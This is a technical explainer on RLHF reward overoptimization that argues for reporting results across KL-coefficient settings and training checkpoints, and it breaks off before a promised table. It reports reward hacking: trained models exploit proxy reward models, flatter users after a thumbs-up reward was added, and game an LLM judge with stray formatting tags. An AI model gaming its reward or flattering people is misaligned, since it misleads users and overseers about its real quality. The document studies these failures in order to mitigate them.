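# Reporting sensitivity curves instead of peak results for RLHF overoptimization methods

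## What does a peak result leave out?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, laid out the standard recipe in three steps:

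1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The result is the starting model.
2. **Reward model.** Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The team trained a second network to predict which answer a labeller would prefer, and to express that as a single number.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The starting model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human judges anything at this stage.

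The number from the reward model is the proxy reward. It stands in for what people want, and it is only as good as a finite pile of comparisons could make it. Push hard enough on step three and the language model finds answers that score well for bad reasons. So trainers usually add a brake, and maximise

$$\text{proxy reward} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{trained model} \,\|\, \text{starting model}).$$

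KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. To estimate it, one samples answers from the trained model and averages the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. A divergence of zero means the two distributions are identical. At 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the trained model's answers are, on geometric average, about 22,000 times more likely than they were before training. The KL coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat, so a divergence of 10 nats lowers the reward by 0.1 points when β is 0.01 and by 1 point when β is 0.1.

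*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) used the penalty to keep the model from drifting too far. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used it to deter the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model saw in training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), most RLHF implementations still rely on it.

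β is measured in reward per nat, so doubling every score doubles the β needed for the same training. A value that works well in one project may therefore not work well in another. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses β values from 0.005 to 0.1 across its four starting models. For two of the models, β came from a sweep over six values between 0 and 0.2.

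A KL penalty (β) that is too weak leads to overoptimization, where proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they trained summarisers at a range of β against an early reward model and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

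Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones, by the same measure, whereas an overoptimized model scores higher even on new prompts, and the problem is the measure itself. Lambert's *Lecture 9* gives an example from production. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model did well on offline benchmarks, but it flattered people so excessively that OpenAI rolled back the update three days after release.

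### A model in place of the labellers

Stiennon and colleagues needed human labellers for every point on their plot. A study that compares several methods at several settings needs so many points that human labelling would be too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the labellers with another model.

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the project of Ouyang and colleagues and treated its preferences as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the labels for checking and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models against a proxy alone and scored the answers with the gold model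 as well. They shifted this gold reward so that the starting model sits at 0, and measured it in standard deviations. Averaged over many prompts, gold reward rose, peaked and fell while proxy reward kept climbing.

A riddle in their appendix shows the mechanism. The riddle was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They had the model write *n* answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, instead of training the model. With 10 answers, the winner was a sponge (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). With 100, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). The wider search had found an answer that the proxy overrates. With 30,000 answers, the winner was a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge, so the gold score doesn't quite match human judgement of riddles either.

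The gold model both wrote the labels and scored the results, so the gap between the two scores comes from the proxy's failure to learn the gold model's preferences. The experiment isolates this source of error and makes it practical to measure repeatedly. Real RLHF has a second source of error, the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want, and Gao and colleagues name its absence from their experiment as their main limitation. They also caution that two reward models may resemble each other more than a reward model resembles a person, in which case the synthetic results might not transfer.

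Later work supports this caution. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge of creative writing on Reddit votes. It agrees with held-out votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but the figure for stories by a heavily optimized model is unknown. In one of their runs, 94% of the outputs from the checkpoint that the gold judge rated highest shared the same opening line. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) took more precautions. They averaged two gold models built on different model families (correlation 0.925) and checked them against three judges from other families, which agreed with the gold reward on 85% to 87% of pairs.

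Gold reward is therefore a decent way to compare how well methods work with a flawed proxy, but it is poor evidence that users would prefer the method that scores higher. That alone is reason to be suspicious of a small lead in gold reward.

### Three plots with the same hump

Researchers have proposed many mitigations, or methods intended to reduce overoptimization, such as reward model ensembles and different penalties. They usually compare these methods by peak result, the gold reward of each method's best setting or best checkpoint. Papers in this area contain many hump-shaped plots of gold reward, and at least three different experiments can produce that shape, so it matters which curve a peak comes from.

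Training a single run with a fixed β, saving checkpoints along the way and scoring each one gives a curve of gold reward over training steps. The highest point on the curve is the best step at which to stop. If the penalty is strong enough, gold reward may not fall after it rises. Wang and colleagues measured the drop from the peak to the end of training and found that it was at most 0.007 standard deviations with β at 0.01 or 0.05, compared with 0.067 with β at 0.001.

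The standard example of a sensitivity curve plots gold reward at the end of many training runs, one for each value of β, with the other settings fixed or retuned as the author states. Each point requires a full training run, which took Stiennon and colleagues about 320 GPU-days for a model of 6.7 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues published an early curve of this kind with human ratings in place of gold reward. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best around 0.01 to 0.02. The direction of these curves is easy to misread, because heavy optimization is on the right of a plot over training steps but on the left of a plot over β.

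A plot of gold reward against KL divergence can come from either of the experiments above, because KL divergence is an outcome of training. The plots look alike even though the best-known ones by Gao and colleagues follow runs with β at zero and the one by Stiennon and colleagues collects runs with different values of β.

Plotting quality against KL usefully shows how much quality a method gains for a given amount of drift, but it leaves out the settings that produced each point. A user sets β and a number of steps, and finds out the KL afterwards. (Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted β during a run to reach a chosen KL, but then the user has to choose that target.) Two methods can trace the same curve against KL even though one ends near the peak at most settings and the other ends past it, where quality has fallen. KL is also unreliable for comparing unlike methods. Gao and colleagues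 found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than picking the best of *n* answers does, and they advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across algorithms.

### Two methods that tie

In this invented example, the baseline is ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty. The mitigation keeps the same penalty but replaces the single reward model with an ensemble of several and combines their scores cautiously. Each cell is the gold reward at the end of one run, on a scale where the starting model scores 0.

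| β | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Mitigation | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A reader who sees only the peaks, both 1.00, would naturally conclude that the ensemble does nothing and should be dropped, since it requires training and running several reward models.

The rows show how each method performs when β is set wrong, which the peaks leave out. If a user picks a β three times too small, the baseline loses 0.70 and the mitigation loses 0.10. At ten times too small, the baseline ends up worse than the model it started from, while the mitigation still keeps more than half its gain. With β three or ten times too large, the mitigation comes out 0.10 behind the baseline, as one might expect if the ensemble adds its own caution to that of the penalty. So the ensemble protects against a weak penalty but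 does slightly worse when the penalty is strong.

Peak results can also mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating a mitigation's advantage. An author who tuned the mitigation but ran the baseline only at β = 0.003 would report 1.00 against 0.30, and the entire lead would come from tuning.

The difference between the three plots matters here because the table records only the end of each run. The baseline's run at β = 0.001 may well have passed through 0.90 on its way down to −0.40, and a user who stopped it in time would have kept the 0.90. If every run had stopped at its best checkpoint, the two rows might look nearly the same. A curve over β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when the runs stopped.

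Raychev and colleagues report a case in which the run with the higher peak later scored lower. They trained one language model against a judge they had prepared for the task and another against the off-the-shelf version of the same judge. They rated both models on an Elo scale, which turns pairwise wins into a single number. The run with the prepared judge had the higher peak, at 803, but by step 460 it had dropped to 501, below the other run's 542. Which judge is better depends on whether anyone would have stopped the first run near its peak.

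### What each side has right

There are good reasons to report peaks. Patterson and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to running experiments, accept the practice for new algorithms. If a method does badly even after extensive tuning, the fault probably lies in the method. And if someone could plausibly automate the choice of a new setting later, it makes sense to test the method now with that setting nearly right. Peaks are also useful to the practitioner described by Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, who wants the top score on one benchmark and doesn't mind tuning extensively to get it. For that person, the table shows a tie, and the method that needs less compute is the better choice.

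Most users don't run a method at its best setting. Patterson and colleagues observe that in most deployments nobody can test many settings, and they generally advise against reporting performance at the best one. Adkins and colleagues object that a performance score alone doesn't show how much of the performance came from tuning to the particular task. Even well-equipped teams try few values. According to accounts that Lambert quotes, the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, swept four learning rates in the supervised stage, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Someone with a smaller budget, who has no gold model to consult and borrows β from a project with a different reward scale, could get any result in the row, of which the peak is the best.

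A peak result shows what a method can reach. A curve helps show what a user who cannot tune perfectly is likely to get, but that also depends on which settings users choose. The invented table covers β from 0.001 to 0.1, and that range was a choice. Without the two left-hand columns, the baseline would be the more forgiving method, with 1.00, 0.70 and 0.30 against the ensemble's 1.00, 0.60 and 0.20. Whether the ensemble is worth having therefore depends on whether people tend to set β too low or too high.

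## What does gold reward over training steps show?

The curve of gold reward over training steps takes the least compute to produce because it needs only one run. A paper can report the last checkpoint, the best one or the whole trajectory, and when a run overoptimizes, that choice can determine which method scores highest.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, passed the proxy reward through a sigmoid function, which capped the reward for any answer at 1. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model for one epoch (a single pass over the prompts), saved ten checkpoints per method, and had another language model compare the checkpoints' answers with the starting model's. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, the last checkpoint of their method won 70.8% of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 0.1% for the last checkpoint of ordinary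 RLHF. They acknowledge that their method does little to improve the best checkpoint, so ordinary RLHF evidently produced a decent model earlier in the epoch and made it much worse with further training.

The main reported benefit is that the win rate stays high for longer, so it matters less exactly when training stops. Reporting only the last checkpoint exaggerates this benefit, while reporting only the best one hides it. Showing it accurately requires the full trajectory or a summary of it, such as the area under the curve.

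Results at the last checkpoint also depend on how many steps training runs. In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF went wrong after about 10,000 steps on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, but after about 1,500 on the 9-billion-parameter version, whose win rate then fell to zero. It didn't go wrong on Qwen3-4B-Base. A comparison at 5,000 steps would make ordinary RLHF, the baseline, look sound on the smaller Gemma model and ineffective on the larger one.

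Reporting the best checkpoint avoids this problem if the run is long enough to reach its peak, but it assumes that someone can see gold reward and stop in time. It also tends to overestimate gold reward because it favors checkpoints with lucky measurement errors. Suppose the true trajectory is flat and each of ten checkpoints has an independent measurement error. The best measured score will be about 1.5 standard errors above the truth on average, and the overestimate will be larger for a method with more checkpoints. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and scoring it on another avoids this bias.

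Stopping in time is harder than a finished plot suggests. *EvalStop* (2026) simulates a shared computing cluster that halts RLHF jobs when their evaluation scores turn bad. When jobs were evaluated only after every 30% of training, the warning came so late that stopping saved less than 1%. Other papers propose warning signs that need no gold model. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the training reward levels off. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tracks the share of answers that look like outliers inside the reward model, compared with the starting model's answers, and proposes stopping when that share climbs.

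### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues found a formula that describes the rise and fall of gold reward. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning without a KL penalty,

$$\text{gold}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on such things as the size of the proxy reward model. To find the peak, set the derivative, *a* − *b* ln *d* − *b*, to zero. This gives

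$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad \text{gold}(d^*) = b\,d^*.$$

Gold reward returns to 0, the level of the starting model, at *d* = e^(a/b), which is about 2.72 times *d\**.

The formula has a convenient property. If *x* is the ratio *d*/*d\**, gold reward as a share of its peak is *x*(1 − ln *x*), and *a* and *b* drop out. Every such curve has the same shape, stretched by different amounts. Gao and colleagues also found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grows roughly in proportion to the steps. One can therefore read *x* as the length of training relative to the best stopping point:

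| Steps, relative to the best stopping point | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, relative to its value at the peak | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 4 | 9 |
| Share of the peak gain in gold reward | 60% | 85% | 100% | 89% | 61% | −30% |

Training for half the ideal number of steps keeps 85% of the gain, while training for twice the ideal number keeps 61%. At three times the ideal number, the model is worse than before training. The left-hand column is the least reliable, because the formula has an infinite slope at zero and Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds there.

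Gold reward from picking the best of *n* answers follows a different formula, *d*(*a* − *b·d*), with its own constants. It peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. The KL divergence for this method is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives about 6 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then found that it still fit new data up to 60,000. They chose the formula for reinforcement learning after seeing the data, so it has not been tested as strictly.

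The reinforcement learning formula also explains why comparisons at the last checkpoint can overstate a mitigation's benefit. When Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy, they could keep *a* constant while *b* fell as the proxy grew. Suppose a mitigation similarly lowers *b* from 0.2 to 0.175, with *a* at 0.5. The peaks are then 0.90 for the baseline and 1.12 for the mitigation, a lead of 0.22. At equal KL divergence, the lead is 0.025 × *d* ln *d*, which grows without limit, so an author could report a larger improvement just by training for longer. The lead is 0.03 at 4 nats, 0.58 at 100 nats and 1.50 at 400 nats.

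### Early stopping as a baseline

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient β in an experiment with a language model and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the runs with a penalty had higher proxy reward but no measurable advantage in gold reward, so the gold curves overlapped. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a smaller KL divergence, which is an earlier point on the shared gold curve. Gao and colleagues liken this to early stopping.

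If they are right, setting β and choosing when to stop are two ways of picking a point on the same curve, and choosing when to stop takes less compute. A single run without a penalty passes through every point, whereas a sweep over β needs a run for each value. Leo Gao adds, in an online discussion of the paper, that runs with a strong penalty take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence.

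This makes early stopping a baseline that every mitigation must beat. A mitigation that only slows the model's drift will look very good beside the last checkpoint of an unpenalized run, because it is still near the peak gold reward and the baseline is well past it. An earlier checkpoint of the baseline would have done just as well. The mitigation raises the attainable gold reward only if it exceeds the highest point on the baseline's trajectory. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes this comparison, and its method exceeds the baseline's peak.

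The comparison is strict because the baseline's stopping point is chosen with perfect knowledge of gold reward. A mitigation that fails this comparison could still help a user who has no gold model and would otherwise have stopped training at the wrong time.

Gao and colleagues are less confident in the KL-penalty result than in their others. They mostly used default settings for their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and saw some evidence that other settings give a different result. However, leogao reports seeing the same pattern in other environments. He adds that the claim is based on the overlap of the gold curves, and that he had no data on how similar the models were. The models can't have been identical, since they earned different proxy rewards at equal KL divergence, but they happened to earn the same gold reward.

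Another complication is that PPO itself limits how far each update moves the model from its recent version. Gao and colleagues don't know why this limit seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

### Results that disagree

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) applied early stopping to every method and found that the KL penalty still helped. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to follow instructions, stopped each run based on its win rate during training, and used GPT-4.1 Nano to compare the models' answers with reference answers.

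| Win rate with early stopping | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |

Some of the gap may come from tuning, because β was chosen by a search, while the runs without a penalty had no such setting to tune. This seems unlikely to explain all 8.6 points on the largest model. The training algorithm may matter more. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of answers, which reduces their algorithm to a simple one without PPO's limit on how far the policy moves. An explicit penalty would then have a larger effect.

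Another of their experiments challenges the idea of a single shared curve. They periodically reset the reference point of the KL penalty to the current model, instead of keeping it at the starting model. On a summarisation task with a gold reward model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way had higher gold reward at a given distance from the starting model than any fixed β produced. It beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, against 62.2% for the ordinary penalty. The two methods tied on one of the four models, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. In theory, moving the reference point should be equivalent to weakening the penalty, but weakening the penalty did not reproduce the gain. A model's quality therefore evidently depends on the path it takes in training as well as its distance from the starting model.

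Early stopping without a penalty is therefore a necessary baseline, but not always the strongest one. Tuning a baseline requires searching over β and, for each β, over the stopping point.

### Checkpoints at several values of β

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, varied both. Direct alignment algorithms skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on preference pairs, with β again setting how closely it must stay to the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues trained summarisers with all 63 combinations of three such algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC), seven values of β and three model sizes from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Each run lasted one epoch, with four intermediate checkpoints. As a proxy for gold reward, they used GPT-4's comparisons of the models' summaries with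 those in the dataset.

With a small β, most runs did best within the first quarter of the epoch, or about 180 steps, and then got worse as KL divergence continued to rise. Someone who looked only at the end of the epoch would have blamed the small β for a decline that came partly from training too long. The 1-billion-parameter models overoptimized almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

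The position of each peak is approximate. With 256 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so neighbouring checkpoints are hard to tell apart. The four intermediate checkpoints are also widely spaced.

Rafailov and colleagues also fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to the win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d*, the form Gao and colleagues use for best-of-*n*, fit about as well as the formula. The hump is therefore well supported, but these data don't determine its exact shape. A follow-up, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), used an actual gold reward model and two epochs of training, but only three values of β.

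### When training continues from a checkpoint

In iterated RLHF, trainers repeat the procedure several times, each time fitting a new reward model to comparisons of the latest model's answers. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. If *k* iterations each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, and *a* and *b* stay the same, the gains add up to

$$\text{gold}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d + b \ln k).$$

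With *k* iterations, the peak is *k* times as far away and *k* times as high. Four iterations would give four times the gain, at 16 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues expected this scaling to fail beyond some number of iterations.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment with a 410-million-parameter language model, four iterations and, for nearly every variant, eight random seeds. Each iteration lasted 6,000 PPO steps, and they measured gold reward every 300 steps on 2,000 instructions. They kept β at 0.0001, which is almost no KL penalty. In the first iteration, gold reward collapsed once KL divergence passed about 200 nats and ended up below the starting model's. Gold reward held up much better in later iterations, but for most variants the gains shrank after the third.

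The most reliable variant went back to the original starting model in every iteration and trained the new reward model on all the comparisons so far. The formula doesn't apply to this variant, because distances don't accumulate across iterations when each one starts over. The variant closest to the formula's assumptions continued from the latest model. It overoptimized, didn't recover, and had an average gold reward no higher than 0 in the third and fourth iterations. A compromise, which started each iteration from a blend of earlier models, improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized most did not recover.

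This failure doesn't refute the formula, which assumes that each iteration contributes a gain. Wolf and colleagues always ran the full 6,000 steps, so the second iteration could begin from a model that was already past its peak. They conclude that early stopping is particularly important when training doesn't reset to the original model between iterations. A badly chosen checkpoint lowers gold reward somewhat in a single run, but without resets it also becomes the starting point for all later iterations.

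Trajectories like these take a manageable amount of compute. Four iterations took about 35 hours per seed on one GPU, and scoring the checkpoints with the gold model took another 18 hours.

### When there is no β to sweep

Many recent training recipes have no KL penalty. Most are for tasks such as mathematics, where a simple rule can check the answer and no learned reward model is needed. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two 2025 examples, by Hu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, and Ackermann and colleagues add GLM-4.5 and Olmo. *Kevin* (2025), which trains a model to write GPU code, reports that reward levelled off with β at 0.001. Strict limits on gradient size kept training stable instead.

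Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on grade-school mathematics suggest that dropping the penalty is safe when the reward is rule-based but not when a language model judges the answers. With a rule-based reward, their 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 72.9% accuracy without a penalty and 72.4% with one. With a small language model as the judge, accuracy was 1.9% without a penalty and 55.5% with one, because the unpenalized model had learned to exploit the judge with stray brackets and formatting tags. Dropping the penalty therefore doesn't carry over to RLHF, where the reward always comes from a learned model.

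Even with rule-based rewards, the trajectory contains information that the final score lacks. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the unpenalized model improved at every difficulty level for the first 250 steps. By step 1,000, its accuracy had risen further on the easiest fifth of the problems, from 87.0% to 87.9%, but had fallen on the hardest fifth, from 15.2% to 14.3%. These changes are small, but accuracy also fell on the three groups in between.

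Without β, the main settings left to sweep are the number of steps and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and their effects are hard to separate. A higher learning rate usually moves the model along its trajectory faster, so a method that leads at step 500 may only be further along the same path, and it may also pass its peak sooner. Many trainers, including Fu and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues, also lower the learning rate gradually over the run. A checkpoint from the middle of a 1,000-step run therefore differs from the final model of a 500-step run, whose learning rate would already have come down. A trajectory shows what a user gets by stopping a given run early, but finding out what a shorter run would have produced requires training it separately.

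## Does a mitigation's lead survive a sweep of the KL coefficient?

Sweeping β tests whether a stronger KL penalty, the simplest fix available, is enough to control overoptimization in ordinary RLHF. If a mitigation's lead disappears once the baseline has the right β, the mitigation was only a substitute for tuning. In three studies that ran such sweeps, each on a different mitigation, the mitigation stayed ahead in most setups, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the baseline's β and stopping point. Each study also left out a part of the curve where the lead might have been smaller.

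### Ensembles at every β

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the oldest of the three studies, has the fullest sweep. Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five copies of a reward model on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. An answer that one copy scores too highly may not get the same inflated score from the others, so comparing their scores can expose the error.

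The study compared three ways of combining the scores from five copies of the reward model. Mean optimization uses the average, and worst-case optimization uses the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average minus λ times the variance among the scores, so a larger λ penalizes disagreement more. Suppose four copies give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6. The average is 2, the lowest score is 1 and the variance is 4, so with λ at 0.5 the uncertainty-weighted score is 0. A plainer answer that gets 1.5 from all five copies scores 1.5 under every rule. The average therefore favours the answer that one copy overrated, while the two conservative rules favour the plainer answer, though none of the three rules can correct a mistake that all five copies make.

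The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and each reward model in the main experiments had 44 million. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues also ran the experiment with a quarter of the gold model's labels flipped. Most PPO runs lasted 3,000 steps.

Their main PPO plot compares peak results, showing each method at the β that gave it the highest final gold reward. With clean labels, that β was 0.01 for all four methods (the three ensembles and a single reward model). With noisy labels, it was 0.1 for mean optimization and 0.01 for the rest. In head-to-head comparisons, the model trained with uncertainty weighting beat the models trained on single reward models 60% of the time with clean labels and 63% with noisy ones.

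A second plot shows the final gold reward at every β tested. The two conservative ensembles matched or beat the average single reward model throughout, so their advantage doesn't come from a badly chosen β for the baseline. Their lead shrank as β grew, presumably because a strong penalty leaves little overoptimization for an ensemble to prevent.

Coste and colleagues also emphasise that the conservative ensembles stopped overoptimizing with β at only 0.01, whereas a single reward model trained on noisy labels needed 0.2 and lost a good deal of gold reward as a result. The single reward model also had its best final gold reward at 0.01, even though it still overoptimized there, so someone who wants the highest gold reward would choose the same β with or without the ensemble. The single model needs a penalty 20 times as strong only if the goal is a curve that never turns down, rather than the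 highest final gold reward.

The main plot averages three PPO seeds, while the plot over β uses one, because Coste and colleagues saw little variation between seeds. The results for single reward models average over all five copies, but each ensemble result comes from one set of five. Rerunning PPO doesn't show how much the result would change with a different set, and the copies did differ. When Coste and colleagues used them to pick the best of *n* answers, the copy with the worst validation loss didn't overoptimize, while some with better losses did. Uncertainty weighting also won with smaller and larger reward models, in 59% and 63% of comparisons, which is reassuring.

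The sweep over β does not vary the stopping point. It records gold reward at the end of training, when the runs with a single reward model and small β were already past their peak. Stopping every run at its best checkpoint would probably have narrowed the ensembles' lead at small β, where it was widest. With the largest reward models (1.3 billion parameters), training took longer to change the language model, and the ensembles' lead became clearer when Coste and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 to 6,000 steps. The lead should grow with training time if much of it comes from the decline of the single-model runs.

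They also ran the methods for 10,000 steps with β at 0.01 and found that the ensembles stayed close to their best gold reward. They conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping, which is a claim about stability rather than a higher peak.

### One reward model, used cautiously

Training several reward models takes a lot of compute. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes SignCert-PO, which works with one. The baseline is the reinforcement learning algorithm Dr.GRPO with a KL penalty. Dr.GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, eight in the main experiments, and computes each answer's advantage, which is its proxy reward minus the average for that prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, so if an error in the reward model flips the sign of an answer's advantage,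 the update moves that answer's probability in the wrong direction.

SignCert-PO reduces the influence of answers whose sign is easy to flip. The reward model first turns an answer into a vector of features, *h*, and its last layer then turns the vector into a score. Let *A* be the answer's advantage and *h̄* the average vector of the answers to that prompt. Changing the last layer's weights by a vector *δ* changes the advantage by *δ* · (*h* − *h̄*), so the smallest change that flips the sign has size

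$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar h \rVert}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − *ε*/Δ. It sets the threshold *ε* for each batch so that Δ falls below it for a chosen share of the answers. Those answers get a negative weight, which reverses the direction in which training pushes them.

For example, an answer with an advantage of 0.5 whose features lie at distance 1 from the average has a Δ of 0.5. An unusual answer with an advantage of 2 at distance 8 has a Δ of 0.25. If *ε* is 0.3, the weights are 0.4 and −0.2, so training reinforces the first answer and suppresses the second, even though the reward model scores the second higher.

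In practice, outliers like this mattered less than answers with an advantage close to zero, which received most of the low weights. A variant that ignored distance and used only the size of the advantage won 54.3% of comparisons in the first setup below, against 60.0% for the full method.

The table gives end-of-training win rates against reference answers. TL;DR is a Reddit post summarisation task, and AlpacaFarm is an instruction-following benchmark. The ensemble uses uncertainty weighting with three reward models.

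| Setup | Starting model | Dr.GRPO | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

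SignCert-PO beats Dr.GRPO in five of the six setups and ties with it in the sixth, TL;DR with Qwen2.5 1.5B. Another mitigation, BSPO, did best in that setup with 78.3%. BSPO keeps the model to answers that the starting model might plausibly have written.

In both AlpacaFarm rows, the Dr.GRPO baseline was so weak that it finished below the starting model, so a user would have done better not to train at all. The SignCert-PO team had searched for the smaller model's β but set the larger model's to 0.01 without a search. A baseline with a tuned stopping point can always stop at step zero, so its score can't fall below the starting model's. Measured against the starting model, SignCert-PO's lead on AlpacaFarm falls from 21.7 points to 10.8 for the smaller model and from 8.5 points to 2.9 for the larger one. SignCert-PO's result for the larger model had a standard deviation of 3.4 points over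 three seeds, so a lead of 2.9 could easily be noise.

### What the stopping point does to a 39-point lead

The lead is largest for Pythia 1B on TL;DR, where SignCert-PO ends 39.0 points ahead of Dr.GRPO. At their best checkpoints, the lead is only 6.3 points (62.1% against 55.8%), so more than four-fifths of the final lead comes from Dr.GRPO's decline after its peak.

The remaining 6.3-point lead looks real. The standard deviations over three seeds were 2.0 points for Dr.GRPO and 0.7 for SignCert-PO, and each seed had its own starting model, preference data and reward model. Even the last SignCert-PO checkpoint, at 60.0%, beats the best Dr.GRPO checkpoint by 4.2 points.

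Two other judges ranked the final models in the same order. GPT-4.1 Nano gave SignCert-PO 78.5% and Dr.GRPO 28.6%, and Gemma 3 27B gave them 43.7% and 13.3%. These checks show that the collapse is not specific to the gold model, but they don't test the smaller lead between the best checkpoints, which is more doubtful.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also compares SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO at three values of the KL coefficient β in this setup. At 0.001, gold reward collapsed for both methods, so SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO had the higher win rate and gold reward. It therefore tolerates a somewhat weaker penalty than Dr.GRPO.

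This comparison only covers β up to 0.01, where the penalty is weak and a mitigation has the most overoptimization to prevent, although the search for the baseline's β went up to 0.2. In a separate plot of Dr.GRPO at larger β, no run reaches SignCert-PO's highest gold reward. This supports the claim that SignCert-PO raises the peak, but it doesn't show whether SignCert-PO lowers gold reward when the penalty is already strong, as the ensemble did in the invented example with the two tied methods.

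SignCert-PO also has its own setting, the share of answers below the threshold. For Pythia 1B, setting that share to 10% gave a final win rate of 20.3%, no better than the baseline, while setting it to 40% gave 60.0%. The lead at β = 0.01 therefore depends on tuning this setting too.

### More preference data changes the comparison

In the TL;DR experiments above, the SignCert-PO team trained each reward model on 116,000 preference pairs, one for each prompt. They then repeated the Pythia 1B comparison with more pairs and searched for β again each time. These are the final win rates, with SignCert-PO at the best of six values of its own setting:

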